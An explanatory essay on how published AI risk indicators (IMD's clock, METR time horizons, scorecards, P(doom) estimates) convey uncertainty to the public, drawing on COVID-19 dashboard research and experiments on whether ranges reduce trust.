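# Communicating AI risk status to the public with honest uncertainty

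## What public AI risk indicators show, and the terms needed to read them

A public AI risk indicator is a published number, level, chart or grade meant to show how serious a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is. Business schools, nonprofit groups, panels of scientists and AI developers produce them. Some indicators reduce a broad judgment to one reading, such as a time on a clock face. Others track a single measurable quantity, such as the length of the software tasks an AI system can finish. These indicators reach voters, journalists, officials and company boards, few of whom will have time to look up the method behind a reading.

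IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs one of the simplest indicators, the *AI Safety Clock*. It shows how close IMD judges the world to be to the point at which AI systems acting without human oversight could do significant harm. Midnight stands for that point, and in March 2026 IMD set the clock at 18 minutes to midnight. On the clock's page, IMD acknowledges "the inherent uncertainties in forecasting AI risks" and disclaims any definitive prediction, but it gives no range, so readers cannot tell whether 15 or 25 minutes would have been just as defensible. Outsiders also cannot trace the setting back to the evidence, because IMD relies partly on a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds.

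### Terms

Status is an indicator's current reading, here 18 minutes to midnight. Trend is the direction and speed of change. IMD (2026) noted when announcing the March move that the clock started at 29 minutes in September 2024, so it has moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in 18 months. A forecast is a claim about what comes next, and people easily mistake a trend for one. At the same speed, the clock would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028, but IMD has never offered that date and its method could not support it.

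A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which a level changes or an action is required, such as the river height at which a town orders an evacuation. IMD writes that the clock's next move will probably depend on "whether certain thresholds are crossed", and it gives AI agents running continuously across organisations with very little human oversight as one sign to watch for. This is looser than a strict threshold because IMD has not fixed how many agents, or how little oversight, would count. AI developers use capability thresholds, which they define by what a system can do, such as giving real help with a serious cyberattack.

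Direct uncertainty is uncertainty about the number itself, and publishers usually express it as a range. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the company Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data. If METR repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in every 100 of its intervals should contain the true horizon, though any particular one might not. Here the range runs from most of a working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work, which a reader who saw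 only "12 hours" would not know.

Indirect uncertainty is uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind a number. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. This doubt is about the test more than any one result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives some of the reasons. About 230 tasks had to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and none was longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human completion times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

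The published range covers some of this weakness. METR's intervals account for which tasks happen to be in the set, and that alone often amounts to a factor of two in each direction. But METR also lists the choice of curve it fits to the results as a source of uncertainty, and other reasonable curves would give recent models a shorter horizon. A narrow range therefore doesn't prove that the evidence is good, because it reflects only the kinds of error that the publisher included in the calculation.

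Trust in the number is the belief that an indicator's figure is accurate, and trust in the source is the belief that its publisher is honest and competent. A reader can have one without the other. Cotra counts METR's software tests among the hardest and best available, but writes that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Conversely, somebody might accept a test score that an AI company publishes and still suspect the company of leaving out the tests that went badly. A survey that asks only whether people "trust" an indicator mixes the two, and good studies measure them separately.

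An indicator gives false reassurance when a calm reading leads people to believe a risk is lower than the evidence shows. It gives a false alarm when it warns of harm that does not occur. Publishers also revise their indicators, as METR's page shows. An update adds new data, as when METR added the model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. A correction fixes a mistake, as when METR fixed an error in its statistical fitting in March 2026 that had affected earlier measurements. A redefinition changes what the indicator measures. METR came closer to that in November 2026, when it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

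### The indicators in public use in late 2026

Symbolic clocks are the oldest kind of indicator. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reassesses its Doomsday Clock every year, and Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* names unregulated AI among the reasons for the 2026 move. Scorecards judge companies rather than the technology itself. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Developers assign risk levels to their own models under documents called safety frameworks. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reported harms, largely from the press. Expert syntheses review the research as a whole, and the main one is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). Countries at an AI summit in Bletchley, England,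 mandated the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

| Kind of indicator | Who publishes it | What it measures | Does it state its uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic clocks | IMD (AI Safety Clock); Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Doomsday Clock) | Judged closeness to catastrophe, from AI alone or from all human-made dangers | No range. IMD adds a general caution in words |
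| Company scorecards | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine AI developers, in the opinion of seven experts | A written account of limitations, but no range and no sign of how far the experts disagreed |
| Measured capability trends | METR | Length of task, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time | Yes: a 95% interval, and notices about weak evidence |
| Developers' risk levels | The developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Whether a model has reached a capability threshold | No common practice; some frameworks lack numerical thresholds |
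| Incident counts | Public databases such as the AI Incident Database | Reported harms and near misses | A bare count cannot show how many incidents went unreported |
| Expert syntheses | Bengio and colleagues, with a panel that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated | The state of the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Only in prose, as there is no single reading to put a range around |

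Only METR's row has a numerical range, but its chart doesn't measure harm. It measures what a model can do on tidy, well-specified tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The clocks address the risk of harm, which is presumably what the public cares about most, but they have no range. Part of the reason seems to be that METR can rerun a model on the same tasks and see how much the result changes, whereas IMD can't repeat a year to see how much its clock setting would change.

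The scorecard is different because the missing information exists, but the Future of Life Institute keeps it confidential. Its experts grade each company separately, and the institute publishes only the average. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the whole panel gave a company a C or whether the C averages an A and an F. Confidentiality may well make the experts franker, but publishing the spread of grades without names would reveal little about who gave which grade. The institute is otherwise open about the scorecard's limits. It writes, for instance, that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the scope of harm.

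Readers can still misunderstand a figure that comes with a range. The earlier METR chart was often misread, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR has had to explain that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by the time a person would need, and not how long an AI system can work alone. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

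### Pandemic dashboards as the closest comparison

There is little research on AI indicators, so most of the evidence about how the public reads risk has to come from other fields. The closest comparison is probably the COVID-19 dashboard. It tracked a risk that changed from week to week, and ordinary people checked it every day, often with no training in statistics. Governments also tied its numbers to rules about what could open and who could travel, so a change in level directly affected people's lives.

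*Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards* (Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest early survey of public COVID-19 dashboards. In July 2020, a panel of 17 researchers, reading in 22 languages, assessed 158 dashboards covering 53 countries. Governments ran 100 of these, and news organisations, universities, companies and volunteers ran most of the rest. The panel recorded what each dashboard was for, what it contained and how it displayed its data.

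Most dashboards did not state their purpose. Of the 45 that did, 25 aimed to build trust and encourage people to follow the rules, 12 to guide local policy and 8 to help individuals judge their own risk. Just 23 named an intended audience, and only one dashboard in eight gave both a purpose and an audience. Ivanković and colleagues suggest, charitably, that a health ministry may think it obvious that it is addressing citizens in order to protect them. They also point out that a team without a definite user in mind ends up publishing whatever might be useful to someone.

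The survey reports less on uncertainty, but its few findings are directly relevant to AI. A quarter of the dashboards gave no source for their data. Nearly half (76) had no text explaining either what the figures meant or how good they were. More dashboards used colour to simplify the picture (93) than wrote anything about data quality (59).

The panel then scored each dashboard from 1 to 5 for "actionability". A dashboard is actionable in this sense if it meets a specific need for information and puts that information in the right hands, at the right time, in a form people can understand. After two rounds of scoring, 20 dashboards had the top mark, and the panel drew out seven features that these had in common:

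- They knew their audience and what it needed.
- They kept the number of indicators small and put them in a sensible order.
- They explained sources and methods.
- They set trends beside the policy decisions of the time.
- They offered local data.
- They broke figures down by group, such as age or ethnicity.
- They used short explanations and visual cues to give a trend its meaning.

The list is best read as expert advice on design, because the panel did not test whether anyone behaved differently after looking at a high-scoring dashboard. The scores were also not very stable, since 40 of the 158 changed between the two rounds.

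Interviews with the builders explain how the gaps arose. In the spring of 2021, researchers interviewed 80 people from 33 teams behind national dashboards in the World Health Organization's European Region. Most teams had launched their dashboards between February and May 2020, usually because a minister or head of government wanted one quickly. They regarded the general public as their main audience, yet none described any direct or formal contact with the public during early development. They had no time for it; one team had 15 to 25 minutes each afternoon to check some 40 million records before the figures were published at four o'clock. Some teams thought explaining a trend went beyond their job of reporting facts and left interpretation to the press.

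Anyone who publishes AI indicators will recognize several of the dashboard teams' worries. Teams feared that people would mistake a small local count for a low risk, the simplest form of false reassurance. Many avoided large changes to their dashboards because the public was used to the original version and trusted it. Looking back, they recommended keeping to essential information and disclosing errors as they happen. These are the teams' own accounts, and a third of the countries with a suitable dashboard did not take part. But their explanation for the missing purpose statements, that they published first and meant to think about readers later, is convincing because it comes up in country after country.

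### Where the comparison weakens

Most pandemic dashboards counted the same things. Of the 158 in the 2020 survey, 150 reported confirmed cases and 136 reported deaths. Harms linked to AI have no such common unit. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a break-in by an AI agent and a wrong answer about medication can't usefully be added together, and AI's part in each may be in dispute. The Future of Life Institute likewise finds harms such as AI-associated psychosis, wrongful deaths and the concentration of power difficult to quantify, attribute or compare across companies.

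AI incident counts also lack an agreed denominator. Health teams divided cases by population or by tests, and even they had trouble because censuses were outdated and they had no good count of migrants or seasonal workers. An analyst could divide AI incidents by users, conversations, models in service or hours of agents' work. Because AI use is growing so fast, the same incidents could give a falling rate per conversation and a rising count per month, and a headline could report either.

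In the pandemic, deaths followed infections within weeks, so critics could compare a warning with what happened. The worst harms that people fear from AI have no such record. IMD's page lists several well-known estimates: a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation, from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton; a 20–30% chance of an existential catastrophe, from Elon Musk; and a 10–15% chance of a civilisational catastrophe, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These refer to different events, and only Hinton's has a timeframe, so their average would not be the probability of any particular event. No past event shows whose judgment deserves more weight, either. IMD regards most such predictions as speculative opinion and compares forecasting uncontrolled AI to a lottery bet in which "we're not even sure if a ticket exists". Even in the pandemic, when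 there were cases to count, only 5 of the 158 dashboards included projections or risk models, which Ivanković and colleagues attribute to the imprecision of early models.

The companies being judged also hold much of the evidence on AI. The Future of Life Institute works mainly from public documents, cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It sent a questionnaire to all nine companies in 2026, and five replied. When a company discloses little, the institute finds it hard to tell whether its safety practices are bad or it is just secretive. During the pandemic, governments also published the numbers by which voters would judge them, but many laboratories and hospitals handled the tests, and outside groups such as the one at Johns Hopkins University compiled their own figures. Far fewer people can look inside an unreleased AI model.

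AI risk indicators are also updated less often than most pandemic dashboards, which changed daily. The Bulletin moves its clock once a year at most, the Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some altogether. IMD counted four major model releases in 25 days at the end of 2025, so a reader who checks an AI indicator may well see a status that is several models out of date.

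The largest difference may be in what a reader can do. People who saw infections rising nearby in 2020 could stay at home, wear a mask or put off visiting a grandparent. Local data and breakdowns by age helped them decide, but neither has an obvious counterpart in AI, where a clock gives the same reading everywhere. The Bulletin uses its clock to inform people and encourage them to campaign, according to *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*, an article from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. For most people, the available responses to AI risk are political, such as voting or joining a campaign, with perhaps a change of chatbot after a company gets a poor grade. All of these take months or years to have any effect, so "actionable" has to mean something different for AI indicators than it did for infection data.

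## Four views on what the public should be told

METR publishes a range beside its figures and IMD does not, which reflects a wider disagreement about what the public should be told. Some people want a number with its uncertainty stated, some want one plain signal, some want separate measurements without an overall verdict, and some want no number where nobody can measure the risk. Few people take the same position on every kind of risk. A statistician who insists on a range around the unemployment figure may see no point in putting one around the chance of human extinction.

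### State the uncertainty in numbers

The best-known advocates of this view are David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, and Alexandra Freeman, Anne Marthe van der Bles and Sander van der Linden, who have worked with him on how people understand evidence. Scientists expect one another to give a margin of error, but many scientists and journalists leave it out when they address the public, for fear that people will misunderstand it or take it as an admission of failure. The four researchers thought too few people had checked whether this fear was justified. They ran surveys on it and concluded that people "can handle the truth", according to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of their 2020 article.

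Spiegelhalter and Freeman's case also rests on the view that people who present evidence should try to inform and not to persuade. Informing works if readers understand the evidence, including its gaps, whatever they then decide to do, while persuading works only if they do what the communicator wanted. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "fostering understanding" and "fostering behavioral change" as separate functions of risk communication. But the essay also shows how easily the two can be confused. It rejects "inform people about AI risk" as too vague a goal and suggests informing people about AI risk so that they choose careers in reducing it.

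The distinction matters for ranges because a persuader has a reason to leave them out. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a persuader could quote only the top to alarm people or only the bottom to calm them. If METR publishes the whole interval, readers can easily spot the omission. The interval also helps readers with different decisions to make, since an official preparing for the worst needs the top and a company that wants to rely on the model for long jobs needs the bottom.

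The surveys by van der Bles and colleagues used quantities estimated from data, such as unemployment, migration, global warming and the number of tigers in India. Their advice carries over easily to time horizons, but it is much less clear whether it applies to an expert's personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The surveys did not include such probabilities, and no sample exists from which to compute an interval.

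### Give one plain signal

People who make clocks and alert levels start from the premise that most warnings get little attention. A flood siren gives no probability, but people who hear it know to move uphill. They think readers learn nothing from a probability range they skip, and that a publisher who insists on including one protects its reputation for accuracy at the expense of the warning.

Some dashboard builders agree. Beth Blauer, who worked on the Johns Hopkins University COVID-19 dashboard, told *Nature*, in remarks quoted by the data visualisation site FlowingData, that colleagues should "make the conclusions as clear as possible" and use the plainest language. She thought the same rules applied to the public and policymakers. Use of the UK government's dashboard suggests why clarity matters to the public. *Tracking and transparency*, a Royal Statistical Society case study, reports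 that 62% of its users viewed it on a mobile device and 89% of visits were for personal reasons, possibly including deciding whether to go out.

Warnings also tend to lose their qualifications when people repeat them, and most of the public will hear an AI indicator's reading second-hand, in a headline or from a friend. "Eighteen minutes to midnight" can be repeated intact because it has no qualifications to drop, but a median reported with an interval and two notes about the test can lose the interval and the notes.

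A simple message can still convey some of the uncertainty. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, another widely used source of pandemic figures, recalled spending hours with her team on chart titles because most people read little else. They made sure the titles said "confirmed" cases and "confirmed" deaths, since the true totals were higher. This wording indicated the direction of the error but not its size.

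Clocks go further, since they replace the figures with a judgment about the setting, and any argument over that judgment takes place before the public sees anything. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also hopes its clock will move people to campaign, which puts it on the persuading side of the line that Spiegelhalter and Freeman draw. Its defenders could fairly answer that a warning is supposed to move people.

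### Publish the measurements and leave out the verdict

METR publishes its time horizons along with their limitations, but does not convert them into a danger rating. Researchers who propose common capability thresholds for AI developers add that any such rating should follow from a rule announced beforehand, because a company that sets the threshold after seeing the result can always choose one its model has not reached.

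The case against an overall verdict is that it hides how much weight someone gave to a model's skill at hacking, its honesty and its developer's security. It also keeps readers from finding the factor they care about most, whereas separate figures show each one and let readers decide how much it counts.

The UK dashboard is the best-documented example of a public body working this way. A team that grew from three people to about 18 combined more than 26 sources and published daily counts of cases, deaths, hospital admissions, tests and vaccinations. About 1.5 million people used it each day. The public saw the latest figures when Downing Street did, and the team released its data and code so that anyone could check them.

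Clare Griffiths, who ran the dashboard, helped write the Royal Statistical Society's case study, so it gives the team's own reasons for leaving things out. The most telling omission was the number of tests sent out, for which the government had set a target. The team might have been able to publish this number, but it shows little about how an epidemic is developing, so the dashboard showed completed tests instead. An AI developer could face a similar choice between reporting how many safety tests it ran and what they found.

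The team left out other information to protect people or prevent misreadings. A map with a dot for each infected person would have been the most detailed and easy to understand, but it would have breached privacy. Figures for whole local authorities would have lost important detail. The team settled on areas of about 7,000 people, then had to explain the unfamiliar unit. It also argued over logarithmic scales, on which each step up the axis multiplies the number by the same amount. Specialists expected them for fast-growing infections, but much of the public could not read them, so the team added a button that let users switch.

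Once, when the daily death count was late, the team published the rest of the data with a warning banner on its website. Some news outlets collected the data automatically, never saw the banner and reported that nobody had died. After that mistake, the team never again released the rest of the data while one part was missing. The episode is instructive but also awkward for this view, because the warning was on the web page but not in the data the outlets collected.

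Making the data public had mixed results too. Around 100,000 people examined the data and code, and they quickly found errors. But some were looking for mistakes so they could ridicule the dashboard, and others could plot the figures selectively to support a theory. When a publisher draws no conclusion from its data, other people can supply their own.

### Put no number on what nobody can measure

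In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against publishing probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They identify three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to someone who doubts it, and argue that all three fail for human extinction.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Choosing the class takes judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people,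 or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a risk is to reason from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any they have seen strike the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

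That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

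A track record normally helps people decide whom to believe, but nobody has one for predictions about extinction. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a superforecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of those have happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record would not be enough to identify a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1% and so reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95%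 sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Under the Brier score, another standard measure, it would take about a trillion. These figures assume that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, but no forecaster makes that many either.

They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Logarithmic scoring also encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates, because assigning 0% to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty.

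Narayanan and Kapoor would still welcome forecasts of milestones, such as how AI performs at realistic work, because events would soon prove them right or wrong. Their concern is with governments that act on somebody's intuition. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden particular people, who are entitled to a better justification. They also don't think numbers work as a signal of concern. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower.

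### The dispute over extinction odds in September 2026

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed and put the risk at ">10% within the next decade". Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the Defense Department's chief technology officer dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's stock market listing paused pending an investigation of the claims.

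The estimate soon changed in the retelling. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, whereas Coxon's deadline was about 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later describes a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same date. If the risk is the same each year, a 10% chance over the shorter period more than doubles the yearly risk. Hubinger's single number with a time limit was close to the simplest form a probability can take, yet the time limit changed within about a week.

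Many readers also misunderstood what kind of number it was. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but people outside heard it as if an airliner manufacturer's head of safety had given one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues convincingly that this is because most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and surgical risks, come from a well-understood procedure, so they assume that an expert's percentage does too. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05% risk of ruin, and later admitted to guessing, would have reason to be angry.

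Estimates of the chance of AI doom are usually called "P(doom)". Shendruk, a journalist, calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign", and some of the people who give them would agree. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but also that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The estimates range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner (2026) includes both in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

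Expert panels don't solve this problem. Scribner also reproduces a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid. Much of that gap probably comes from what each panel meant by a catastrophe, but a reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that the experts disagreed by a factor of 20 or more.

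The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to publish a number leaves people to guess one. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, backed Coxon by describing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, but gave no probability (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One reader might take "meaningful" as 2% and another as 30%, and neither would know that they disagreed. Coxon's own post gave no probability either, and Fortune (2026) reported criticism that its generalities would only raise public fear and lead to "terrible policy". Defenders of forecasting add that a number lets others see when an expert has changed their mind. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on AI risk compared with other dangers, and any budget implies some estimate of the risk.

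A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, but if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that. They recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and the reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because unreliable numbers are as much a reason to distrust a low estimate as a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer, however, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people.

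Valentine considers four ways an expert might answer a question about AI risk and finds a drawback in each. A full explanation (there are no good models, but if forced I would say 20%) is accurate but "does not usually survive being quoted out of context". Saying "a small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate. The median from a survey is correct but is somebody else's opinion, and declining to answer conveys almost nothing.

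In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tries to keep numerical estimates while showing how much is unknown. Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence in favour supports a "Belief" of 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures what the observer does not know, and it would close if the observer saw the hidden sides.

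Two experts who both say 25% may therefore mean very different things. One may have strong evidence on both sides, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, and no real ignorance. The other may have almost no evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that experts would be guessing these numbers too, but experts can answer the questions in words, and the public would have learned more about Hubinger's estimate from either answer than from the percentage.

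Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the term "superforecaster", is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast losses of increasing size, from a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford sees an advantage in this because we can observe smaller disasters and may learn something from them about larger ones. By September 2026 the project's forecasters had put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A good record of forecasting small losses would make those figures more credible, but it would not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because an AI escaping human control might have little in common with earlier accidents.

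### Where the views part

The Cambridge researchers and the makers of clocks make opposite predictions about whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. If people who see a range believe the figure a little less but trust its publisher as much as before, the main practical argument for leaving ranges out fails. If they start to distrust the publisher, or treat the range as permission to ignore the warning, the plain signal looks better. Either result would have to hold for AI risk as well as for unemployment. If readers mistake a range around an expert's guess for a measured margin of error, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, because the range would make the guess look more scientific than it is.

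Clocks and levels also depend on people reading them correctly. Readers need to come away with roughly the intended degree of concern and agree with one another about what a setting means. If many people took 18 minutes to midnight as a forecast, or if "high" meant 5% to one person and 60% to another, that would be strong evidence against using clocks and levels. The case for publishing separate measurements also depends on how well people understand them. If people given six figures and no summary reached worse conclusions than people given one level chosen by experts, leaving out the experts' verdict would be a disservice to them.

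A reassuring result may mislead under any of the four approaches. A low risk level can suggest safety when the evidence is merely thin, and a good result on one measurement can reassure people about dangers that nobody tested. METR's approach is sound if readers notice a plainly worded limit and adjust for it. If they behave like the news outlets that reported no deaths, the limits need to be part of the number itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on how people respond to "nobody can estimate this". If most hear it as "there is nothing to worry about", withholding a number is also harmful.

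The last disagreement is over revisions, and it affects those who publish measurements most, because new data and better methods will keep changing their figures. The UK team found that users disliked delays and large corrections, so it added warnings that explained when and why a figure had changed. Publishers can revise often if people who receive such explanations keep trusting the source. But if each change makes people less willing to believe the next figure, a clock that moves once a year has an advantage, partly because no later evidence can show that its old settings were wrong.

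## Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Researchers can test the fear that a range makes a figure seem unreliable by showing two groups the same figure, giving only one group the range, and asking both how much they believe the figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five such experiments with 5,780 people. Its results are the basis for the claim that people "can handle the truth".

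### Ranges and vague caveats

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Every text gave a central estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how uncertain the number was, how much they trusted it and how trustworthy the text's writers were.

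Both the range and the vague sentence made the number seem more uncertain, but only the vague sentence clearly damaged trust. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range (a gap that chance could explain) and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order. The vague sentence gave readers less information than the range did, yet it lowered trust in the number almost five times as much. The researchers suspect that a range is precise enough to keep the admission of uncertainty from looking like incompetence.

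The format of the caveat mattered more than its size. In one experiment, 877 people thought the unemployment figure was about equally uncertain whether its range was halved or doubled, presumably because few of them knew whether 71,000 either way was a lot. In another, 1,200 people read a news story about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Calling this "an estimated 116,000" did not change their trust in the number, and they did not notice any uncertainty. Writing "±99,000", or giving a range with no central figure, lowered trust in the number by about half a point. Giving a central figure followed by a range did not reliably lower it. Compared with no caveat, none of the formats lowered trust in the civil servants behind the figures.

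The range in that story was 17,000 to 215,000, so the top was nearly 13 times the bottom. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is proportionally about as wide. This is encouraging for METR, but the story also gave the total number of unemployed people, and the researchers averaged the answers about the two figures.

The next experiment used migration from the EU to test whether a divisive subject would produce a different result. Its 1,050 participants matched the UK population on age, gender and region. The range again did not reliably reduce trust, but an explicit statement that the figure could be higher or lower cut trust in it from 3.90 to 3.28. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure and its source less even without the range, and adding the range did not widen the gap. However, van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's beliefs about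 climate change or gun laws influenced how they interpreted a range.

The last experiment ran on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. The site randomly showed visitors one of three versions of a story about a rise in unemployment, giving the rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate followed by "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the final sample, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not detectably change trust in it, in the statisticians or in the journalist. The experiment tested real news readers, but only those who chose to take a survey. Nearly three-quarters were men, about as many had a degree, and they thought highly of the statisticians whichever version they saw.

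### The same test with COVID-19 figures

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries between March and May 2020. The 10,519 participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read the vague sentence. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, an effect detectable only because the sample was so large. It did not reliably change trust in the people who produced the number. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. These effects were similar in almost every country. The main exception was South Korea, where the range lowered trust in the number more.

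The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, a shift of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is moderate.

| Effect of adding a caveat | Range, van der Bles and colleagues (four online experiments) | Vague sentence, same experiments | Range, Kerr and colleagues (12 countries) | Vague sentence, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
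| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 | No reliable change | −0.09 |

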